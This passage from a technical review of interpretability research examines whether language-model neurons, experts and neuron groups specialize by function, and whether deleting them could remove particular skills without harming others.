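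Bolukbasi and colleagues gave this warning earlier, and it is especially relevant to removing dangerous skills. Instructions for breaking into a network are rare in ordinary text. If a neuron helps with both those instructions and recipes, an audit on ordinary text will probably detect only its role in recipes.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) addresses a similar concern with an experimental design for models that write code. It argues that any interpretation of a neuron consists of a set of inputs and a rule for turning activations into a statement. The design uses three sets of inputs: one has the construct of interest in its proper role, another has the same token outside that role, and the third is ordinary code. If the token were "for", the first set would contain loops and the second might contain English comments. A neuron that is equally active on both sets responds to the word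 rather than to the loop.

inneratom-ai, whose post compared 23 models' sparsity, raises another problem of this kind. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons inside the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. In those models, much of the apparent tidiness therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The objection doesn't touch Cammarata's 90%, since Qwen3-32B has no router, but inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that figure.

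### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship program, study what each neuron contributes to the model's output. Most descriptions of neurons, including those that made neurons seem impossible to interpret, concern the inputs that activate them. A neuron's contribution to the output should be simpler to describe, because a neuron can only add a multiple of one vector, vᵢ, to the residual stream.

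To read that vector they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes it as reading an activation by its average first-order effect on the model's present and future outputs. For a neuron in layer ℓ with activation aᵢ, the result is a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W J_ℓ (aᵢ vᵢ)

The matrix J_ℓ measures how much a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ changes the final residual stream, averaged over many texts. The model uses the matrix W to turn the final vector into scores for tokens. If the highest scores go to "John", "Johns" and "Johnny", the neuron promotes the name John. If they go to "John" and "volcano", the neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once.

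Shone and Dunlap found that neurons did the latter in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to a different layer. They reported that the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has one job, which is to promote "John". It does this both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name. The neuron also illustrates how signs work in gated neurons. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of its outgoing vector.

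The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. A neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative could therefore pass the test in every case. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some text positions in the lens's average contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the result. The lens translates everything into tokens, so it probably suits neurons that promote words better than neurons that, for example, help a later attention sublayer find the start of a sentence.

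*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect results like these. Linsefors thinks that well-trained models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because using it everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, 352,256 neurons all add to a vector with 4,096 entries, which is 86 neurons per entry. A method that splits a model's weights into components also found fewer active components in the feed-forward sublayers than there are neurons.

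This view fits the toy experiment with 30 units, which resembled the residual stream more closely. It is harder to reconcile with the sparse autoencoders that split neurons in InceptionV1. Those neurons were in the early layers, whereas Cammarata's architectural explanation concerns the late ones.

### One job, many skills

Even if Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap are right about nearly every neuron, and each has a single job, deleting one can still damage several skills, because many skills may depend on that job. Deleting the John neuron to make a model worse at cracking passwords would also make it a little worse at questions about the New Testament. Similarly, an image classifier may do worse on both cats and cars without its detector for V shapes.

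The circuit for the Dallas question contains more examples. Its "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds primarily to Houston, and its "say Austin" group includes one described as "words ending in 'un'". Both descriptions are short, but neither is specific to naming state capitals. A neuron's description is therefore a poor guide to how many skills depend on it. Finding out requires ablating the neuron and testing the model on other tasks.

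Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes facts easier to trace but not easier to delete, since each concept presumably helps with other facts too.

Neurons with one job that several skills share may even be worse for a developer than neurons with several unrelated jobs. Suppose a model has 51 skills that each depend on 1,000 neurons, and the developer deletes the 1,000 used for breaking into computer networks. If each of these neurons also has an unrelated job in one of the other 50 skills, chosen at random, each of those skills loses about 20 neurons, or 2%, and the damage may be hard to notice. If instead every neuron has a single job, but 400 of the 1,000 do things that ordinary programming also requires, such as keeping track of variables,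 programming loses 40% of its neurons. Programming is probably one of the skills the developer most wants to keep.

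## Groups of neurons that share a function

When skills share many neurons, a developer may get better results by looking for groups of neurons that work together than by judging neurons one at a time. If every neuron in a group served the same function, the developer could remove that function by deleting the group, with little effect on other functions. Some models are built with their neurons already in groups, and researchers have found several ways to group the neurons of other models.

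### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the neurons come in groups called experts, and the router that chooses among them is usually a single matrix. Multiplying it by the token's vector x gives one score for each expert, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

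MoE(x) = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here gᵢ(x) is the router's weight for expert i, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts in each layer and uses four for each token. The main advantage is that this saves computation, since the model can have many parameters and use only a fraction of them at a time.

The router learns which experts to use during training, and developers don't assign each expert a function. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) explains that routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, known as load balancing.

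### Sorting an ordinary model's neurons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, showed how to divide an ordinary model into experts after training. Because the sublayer's output is a sum over its neurons, moving a neuron to a new position, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. In matrix form, if a is the row of activations, V the matrix of outgoing weights and P a matrix that reorders neurons, then

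aV = (aP)(PᵀV)

because PPᵀ is the identity. The difficult part is deciding which neurons belong together. They made groups of 32 neurons, or 128 groups per layer in T5-Large, and tried two procedures:

- Weight clustering treats each neuron's incoming vector kᵢ as a point in space and puts nearby points in the same group. It uses a version of the k-means algorithm that keeps the groups equal in size.
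- Co-activation grouping runs the model on training examples. For each pair of neurons, it multiplies their activations on every input where both are positive and adds up the products. These totals become the strengths of links in a graph, which a partitioning algorithm then cuts into equal groups with strong links inside them.

To save computation, they also trained a small network to predict which groups would be most active on each input, and ran only those. This step does change the output, because the skipped groups may contain active neurons. The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large, fine-tuned for each task, with 20% of its groups running.

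| Grouping | Sentiment (SST-2) | Entailment (MNLI) | Reading comprehension (RACE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All neurons running | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random groups | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Weight clustering | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Co-activation | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

Much of the saving comes from activation sparsity and doesn't depend on natural groups, since even random groups work fairly well. Grouping neurons by co-activation recovers a little over 60% of the accuracy that random groups lose on each task. This is reasonable evidence that some neurons regularly work together, but they may do so for many different purposes. In a smaller T5, the router selected some groups for more than 80% of film reviews and others for fewer than 10%.

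### Functional experts

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the first, asked whether such groups correspond to functions. They studied only the encoder, the part that reads the input, in two models. One was T5, whose neurons they sorted into 16 groups per layer. The other was Switch Transformer, a similar model from Google that sends each token to one of 16 built-in experts in every second layer.

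They tested 576 narrow abilities, which they call sub-functions, each set up as a choice between two labels. These were of three kinds:

- 529 concern word senses, such as telling apart sentences that use the same word in two different meanings.
- 39 concern facts. Each covers one relation, such as "capital of", and asks whether a statement is true or has had one of its names swapped for another.
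- Eight are tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and grammatical acceptability.

To score a neuron, they took its highest activation on any token of each example and ranked the examples from highest to lowest. At each positive example, they calculated what share of the examples up to and including that one were positive. The mean of these shares is the average precision. For the ranking +, +, −, +, −, −, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. As with predictivity, they also scored the reverse ranking and kept the higher result.

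For each sub-function, the study listed the top 1% of neurons in each layer. In untrained models, any two lists shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In the trained models, lists for the same kind of sub-function overlapped much more than lists for different kinds. Some neurons still ranked high for both facts and tasks.

They then counted how many marked neurons each expert contained. If the marked neurons were scattered at random, the number in one expert would follow the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the number of aces in a hand of cards. An expert with so many marked neurons that chance would produce the count less than once in a thousand times is a functional expert. The modularization degree measures how concentrated the neurons are:

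degree = (r / n) / (Mk / N)

Here r is the expert's total count over all M sub-functions of one kind, n is the number of neurons in the expert, k is the number marked for each sub-function, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons in 16 experts of 192. Marking one per cent of the neurons, about 31, for each of the eight tasks gives 8 × 31 = 248 marks, so each expert should get about 15.5 by chance. An expert with 51 marks has a degree of (51/192) / (248/3,072), or 3.3.

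That is about average for T5's functional experts for tasks. T5's averages for facts and word senses were 2.7 and 2.0, and all three averages for Switch Transformer were between 1.5 and 1.6. So even in functional experts, most neurons are not on the list for any given sub-function. The next table shows what share of all experts passed the test.

| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
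| T5, untrained | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, trained | MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch, untrained | Random | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch, trained | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch, trained | Built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of random groups in the trained models pass a test designed to exclude chance, because the test assumes the lists for different sub-functions are unrelated. If one neuron is on 300 of the 529 word-sense lists, any group that contains it gets 300 marks at once. Random groups in the trained model are therefore the proper baseline. Against that baseline, the evidence for functional experts is strong for tasks and facts but modest for word senses.

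The evidence that groups of neurons specialize by function is stronger for Switch Transformer than for T5. MoEfication groups T5's neurons by whether they are active on the same inputs. Such neurons tend to score alike on any sub-function, so this method inevitably concentrates each sub-function in certain groups to some extent. Applying MoEfication to an untrained T5 would have shown how large this effect is, but Zhang and colleagues grouped the untrained models' neurons only at random. Switch Transformer doesn't have this problem because its designers fixed the groups before training.

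### Disturbing functional experts

To see whether T5 depends on these groups, Zhang and colleagues divided each layer more finely, into 96 experts. They ranked the experts by their combined scores on four tasks and added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every neuron in the top-ranked ones. Adding this noise to 10% of the experts in the last four layers, or about 3% of all the experts, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to random guessing.

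Zhang and colleagues also tested five tasks that they had not used in the ranking, and performance fell on these too. They take this as a sign that the experts' role generalizes, which is fair, but it also means that the experts are not specific to one task. The ranking made this likely, because an expert with a high combined score on sentiment, paraphrase and grammar is probably useful for classification in general. To test specificity, they could have ranked experts for sentiment alone and then measured performance on grammar.

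When more than 6% of neurons received noise, adding it to whole experts did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. Zhang and colleagues infer that neurons in an expert cooperate. That may be right, but they don't report results for adding noise to randomly chosen experts, so the damage could partly come from disturbing any set of neurons that are active together.

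Switch Transformer was fine-tuned on 128 examples of each of seven tasks, and its router was changed so that it could choose only from certain experts in the last four layers.

| Experts available | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All | 73.23 |
| No functional experts | 72.78 |
| Only functional experts | 74.45 |

The model scored 0.45 points lower without its functional experts. Results for single tasks typically varied by one to four points between repeated runs, so this difference could be chance. On two of the tasks, the model did better without them. The 1.67-point gap between the last two rows is harder to dismiss because both versions had the same number of experts to choose from. Functional experts therefore seem useful but not necessary, at least when the model can adapt. Fine-tuning retrained the router and the neurons' outgoing weights in those layers, so the remaining experts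 could have compensated for the missing ones.

### Groups settle before neurons

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by score in every copy and calculated the rank correlation between consecutive copies, then did the same for single neurons. The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the neuron rankings didn't stabilize until about 75%.

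An expert's score is an average over its neurons, and averages fluctuate less than individual values, which partly explains why experts settle earlier than individual neurons. But random groups of the same size also settled later than the real experts, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model first forms a coarse division of labour between groups of neurons, and that the functions of individual neurons settle later.

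For T5, however, the result applies only to what each group is good at, not to which neurons belong to it, because the neurons were grouped using the final checkpoint. Grouping them by their activations in earlier checkpoints might have produced different groups.

### Finding groups without preset functions

All of these experiments began with a list of functions that people had chosen. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to find the functions and the groups at the same time. They ran three Qwen2.5 models on a collection of instructions and recorded how active each neuron was on each instruction, relative to its own average. Their algorithm then splits both the neurons and the instructions into K modules, so that every module has a set of neurons and a set of instructions. It tries to maximize

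L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average activation of neurons on the instructions in their own module. B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes (neurons times instructions), which prevents one module from absorbing nearly everything. The algorithm starts with an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises L most. It then does the same with the instructions, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

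With ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming and another for writing. With 20, programming split into parts such as debugging and software systems, and writing into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model, a simple classifier identified an instruction's category from the average activations of 15 modules with 82% accuracy, compared with 79% for modules from ordinary k-means.

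Yu and colleagues' method guarantees that no two modules share a neuron, so it would produce what they call decoupled modules even in a model with no natural ones. The classifier shows that the modules carry information about the subject of an instruction, but differences in vocabulary could explain this. Their main experiments don't switch any module off, so they provide evidence only of selectivity.

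*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Goodfire, November 2026) instead groups neurons by their estimated effects on the output. For each of ten million passages, the method selects the five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the largest attribution scores for the next token. It links two neurons in a graph if they are selected together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then searches for tightly linked communities. It excludes 17 neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all passages, because they would otherwise appear across the communities.

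Many of the resulting communities are tiny. The last two columns of the table give the model's top prediction before and after the researchers set the community's activations to zero.

| Function | Neurons | End of the passage | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a word that can follow "an" | 6 | "services play an" | essential | crucial |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 9 | "envelopes so that there" | are | is |
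| Detecting a plural ending | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are | leaders |
| Copying a name from earlier text | 7 | "should check the" | Delta | location |

In the third example, the model without the nine neurons continues as if the input contained "some NGO", after which "leaders" is a sensible next word.

The researchers measured these effects by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change. On 8,000 passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons in the first row gave a median divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept those six, plus four generally active neurons, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, the median was only 0.05. For this one choice, the six neurons are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient within their layers, although the attention sublayers and all the other layers kept working.

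On passages where the community passed the tests, removing any one of its six neurons barely changed the model's output, because the others made up for it. But in the copying community, removing just one neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities of up to 128 neurons passed both kinds of test in at least one layer on 10.3% of new passages. In a smaller comparison, the rate was 9.9%, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities. Such communities therefore don't yet explain most predictions, either because the predictions depend on more neurons or because the method misses the right ones.

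The evidence that the "an" community is specific to that word is encouraging but incomplete. Its six neurons were both necessary and sufficient on 20,339 passages, 99.7% of which ended in "an". But if the neurons also helped with something else that required many other neurons, they would fail the sufficiency test there, and the count would not include the damage from removing them.

These communities are also much narrower than a skill. Of those the researchers classified, common phrases such as "each other" account for 42%, and retrieval and computation account for less than 4%. A developer who wanted to remove a model's programming ability would have to find which of thousands of communities that ability uses, and many of those would probably also serve ordinary English.

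### What built-in experts specialize in

The experts in mixture-of-experts models are much larger units, and researchers disagree about whether those in current models specialize by token, topic or task. Developers of several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE, reported that texts from different fields activate different experts, but Mixtral's developers saw little sign of this. Three papers from 2026 question how far such specialization goes, and a fourth argues that experts specialize in narrow tasks.

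Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores and therefore similar experts. They put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into computer code and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b routed it to. The two sets of experts were largely the same in the first layer and overlapped less in later layers. Because the token was the same in both cases, the comparison shows that early routing depends mostly on the token and later routing increasingly on the context.

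Context need not correspond to a topic that a person would recognize. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert patterns overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found even less sign that experts specialize by topic. They grouped the questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, into nine fields and listed the experts with the highest average router weight in each. In OLMoE, which uses eight of its 64 experts per layer for each token, the average overlap between two fields was 0.87 on the Jaccard index, so more than seven of the eight top experts were the same, compared with one by chance. The overlap was almost the same in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. According to their qualitative analysis, the shared experts handle syntax and the structure of reasoning,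 while less-used ones handle knowledge of particular fields.

The choice of token probably exaggerates the overlap between the experts used for different fields. The router's weights were normally recorded only at the last token of a question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in much the same way whether they are about law or chemistry. If a few experts specialize in that ending, they will receive high weights in every field.

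Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the passages in which its output was largest and had a language model describe the expert in one sentence. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine". A second language model then used the descriptions to judge which new passages each expert was active on. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of active passages the judge finds with the share of its choices that are correct.

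They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors to the expected word. Only eight experts per layer contribute to any given token, so an expert usually met this criterion just by being chosen. The result is still informative, because an expert picked at random would be among the chosen eight only one time in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. This adds no further evidence, because an expert picked at random would be left out 87.5% of the time.

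Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons in experts separate concepts better than neurons in ordinary models do. However, they tested each expert's neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, which raises the same problem of presorted tokens that inneratom-ai described.

Lasy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about experts. They used sparse autoencoders to break the router's input into features, found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would be spread across about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features were spread across 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One cluster is too strict a standard, because a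 broad subject like medicine could easily cover several, but the experts are still closer to random collections than to single subjects.

The two teams' scores differ partly because they used different tests. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a judge that always answers "active" scores 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the passages active, which lowers that judge's score to 0.26. On this harder test, descriptions from Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, while descriptions based on each expert's 45 most predictive features scored 0.60 and 0.49.

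The teams also looked at different tokens. Herbst and colleagues wrote descriptions from the passages where an expert's output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues considered every token the router sends to it. An expert could have one main function that accounts for its largest outputs and many minor ones, much as Goodfire's researchers found for single neurons. If so, both descriptions could be accurate, but the one that includes the minor functions matters more to anyone who wants to delete the expert.

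Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts have such mixed roles. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. A load-balancing penalty may also discourage specialization when developers apply it to small batches of text, because it spreads each batch's tokens over all the experts even if the batch contains only a few subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite evidence that models trained this way use the same experts for every topic.

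Some experts matter more than others for certain skills. Lasy and colleagues cite one study that removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, and another that switched refusals on and off by ablating a few experts. They point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a skill, but not what else it does. One expert they describe handles both instructions to C compilers and text about herbs and spices, so deleting it to make a model worse at programming could also make it worse at recipes.

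## Separate neurons for language and for kinds of reasoning

Neuroscientists have mapped which broad skills share regions of the human brain, which gives researchers a list of functions to look for in a language model. The brain's language network responds to words and sentences. The multiple demand network responds to hard problems of many kinds, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. A third network supports theory of mind (reasoning about what people believe and feel), and a fourth supports intuitive physics (reasoning about how objects behave).

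Evelina Fedorenko and Hope Kean of MIT found that people with severely impaired language can still do well on tasks that require logical reasoning (Michalowski, *Separating logic and language*, 2026). It isn't obvious that a language model should have similar divisions, since it does arithmetic and social reasoning in text.

### The language localizer

Neuroscientists find a person's language network with a test called a localizer. They record brain activity while the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test to ten language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". They ranked each model's units by how reliably they activated more for sentences, and ablated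 the top 1%.

Their units are entries of the residual stream, recorded after every layer, rather than feed-forward neurons. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries therefore has 131,072 units. Setting an entry to zero after layer 10 erases everything the first ten layers added to it, which is much more than one neuron's contribution.

Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with a random 1% of its units turned off, but with the language units turned off, it mostly repeated the word "fool".

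AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two other localizers from neuroscience. For the multiple demand network, they compared hard sums like 151 + 192 with easy ones like 7 + 15. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or records. Each row of the table shows an average over ten models, but the first row uses a partly different set from the other two.

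| Localizer | Test | Intact | Selected 1% off | Random 1% off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences and non-words | Grammar (BLiMP) | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| Hard and easy sums | Mathematics (MATH) | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Beliefs and photographs | False and true beliefs (ToMi) | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

BLiMP tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, so guessing would score 50%. Removing the language units eliminates most of the models' accuracy above that level. Removing the mathematics units has barely more effect than removing random units. Removing the theory-of-mind units has no more effect than removing random ones on average, although AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of specialization in four of the ten models.

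Results were more discouraging in a larger study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which used the two reasoning localizers on 11 language models and five models that also process images. Ablating the 1% of units that a localizer selected did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating random units on any of six tests. On MATH, ablating the units with the lowest activations lowered accuracy most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

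The language result also lacks specificity. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task presented in words, whereas Fedorenko and Kean's patients could still reason. The units the localizer found are therefore necessary for language, but not only for language.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the language units have much to do with language. A few entries of the residual stream are up to 20 times larger than the others in the same layer, and even storing them imprecisely can ruin a model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localizer picks out these outliers. The worry is reasonable, but size alone would not put an outlier at the top of the localizer's ranking. The localizer ranks units by t-values, which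 divide the difference in a unit's activation between sentences and non-words by the uncertainty of that difference, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged. Comparing the language units with other units whose activations are similarly large would settle the question.

### Circuits for grammar and for other tasks

Hanna and colleagues used circuits instead. They compared five tasks that test formal competence, or getting the form of language right, with five that test functional competence, which also takes knowledge or reasoning. One formal task is subject-verb agreement, and one functional task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number above 42.

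Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward sublayers. They ranked the connections for each task in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using an attribution score based on integrated gradients. They then kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered input. The average circuit contained 0.7% to 3% of the model's connections, depending on the task.

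They compared the circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the connections in two tasks' circuits. Cross-task faithfulness is the fraction of its normal performance on one task that the model recovers when only the other task's circuit works normally.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
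| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 |

The last cell has two values because either task can supply the circuit. There is hardly any sign of a language network in the overlap scores, since two formal tasks share little more with each other than with functional tasks. The two families do separate on cross-task faithfulness, and a clustering algorithm put all five formal tasks in a group of their own. Hanna and colleagues give more weight to cross-task faithfulness because it counts important connections more heavily than unimportant ones. That seems right, but 0.11 is still low, since it means that a circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another.

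More closely related skills may share more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) reports that several kinds of agreement depend on common units. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks were more varied and included naming the category that roses belong to and forming the plural of an invented noun.

Circuits of this type are also too coarse to show whether tasks use different neurons. Every circuit included every feed-forward sublayer, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in a sublayer and still appear to share it. Hanna and colleagues ran a finer version, in which formal and functional tasks separated more clearly, but its "neurons" were entries of each component's output vector.

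### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han and colleagues looked at the feed-forward neurons themselves. They used 46 tasks, sorted into four domains by the brain network each task would probably involve.

| Domain | Tasks | Example | Altered version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 8 | "Some customers know these" (men) | "Some customers know this" (man) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 (3) | 130 − 129 (1) |
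| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath (floats) | An iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) | Ali lost the competition (sad) |

The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only tasks on which it answered both versions correctly at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%). They then ranked every neuron by attribution patching, computed at the last token before the answer, and listed the top 0.1% that supported the correct answer. These lists contain between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on model size.

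Neuron lists for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference was significant within each domain and in each of the six models. In every domain, most of the listed neurons were in the middle and later layers, so the domains weren't in separate parts of the network. Only the language lists also included many neurons from the early layers.

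Han and colleagues also ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps, without the domain labels, and set it to produce four groups. These groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, on a scale where 1 means two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree only by chance.

### How much the tasks share

A Jaccard index understates how much two lists have in common, because it divides by the number of neurons on either list. If both lists contain n neurons and share m of them, then

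J = m / (2n − m), so m/n = 2J / (1 + J)

An index of 12.9% therefore means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, and an index of 3.0% means that two tasks in different domains share about 6%. On lists of 2,000 neurons, that's about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains, compared with 2 for two random lists.

The domains are real but far from self-contained. A typical task shares less than a quarter of its top neurons with another task in its own domain, while tasks in different domains share about 60 times as many as chance would predict. Some of the neurons shared across domains probably matter for almost any task, such as those that help a model produce a short answer when a prompt asks for one.

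The separation also depends on the cutoff for each list. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with four cutoffs. The table converts their Jaccard indices into the share of each list that overlaps.

| Share of all neurons on each list | Shared within a domain | Shared across domains | Expected by chance | Ratio of Jaccard indices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 23% | 5% | 0.05% | 5.4 |
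| 0.1% | 23% | 6% | 0.1% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 18% | 9% | 1% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 25% | 19% | 5% | 1.4 |

Han and colleagues suggest that longer lists include more neurons that are only weakly involved in a task and that many tasks share. They add that the ratio must fall somewhat because large lists drawn from the same neurons have to overlap, but chance overlap explains very little of the fall. Random lists of 5% would have a Jaccard index of only 2.6%, and subtracting that from both figures raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5, so their first explanation is the important one. Specialization is strongest among a task's few most influential neurons, and the domains share more neurons as influence decreases.

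The average for tasks in the same domain also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and accounts for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Some of those pairs are near-duplicates, such as adding two numbers and adding three. If all four domains counted equally, the average would fall from 12.9% to 11.4%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### Similar skills or similar prompts

The four groups could also reflect vocabulary instead of skill, since physical questions mention objects and materials while social ones mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

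The researchers also ran the whole analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores were far below chance because the model tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. Its neurons showed a weaker form of the pattern, with overlap 2.7 times as high within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. GPT-2 therefore separated language from reasoning but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

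This is good evidence that the pairs of prompts don't produce the four groups by themselves. It is weaker evidence that the groups reflect reasoning rather than subject matter, because GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and probably represents the subject matter less well, in addition to reasoning less well. Han and colleagues also exaggerate when they call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker. The gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2, compared with at least 0.68 in the large models.

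In the other test, Han and colleagues replaced neuron overlap with four measures of how similar two tasks' prompts are, and ran the same clustering with each.

| What the clustering used | Agreement with the four domains |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

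An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a word or sentence. None of the text measures recovered the domains nearly as well as the neurons did. In a regression that controlled for text similarity, belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap. But the coefficient was only 0.14 when the regression controlled for sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. Sentence-level meaning thus seems to account for a fair part of the effect, though not all of it.

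The format of the prompts may also contribute to the separation. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Format can't fully explain the separation, since arithmetic problems written in symbols and in words used many of the same neurons. An easy test would be to put social and physical questions into one template and check whether they still use different neurons.

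### Switching the neurons off

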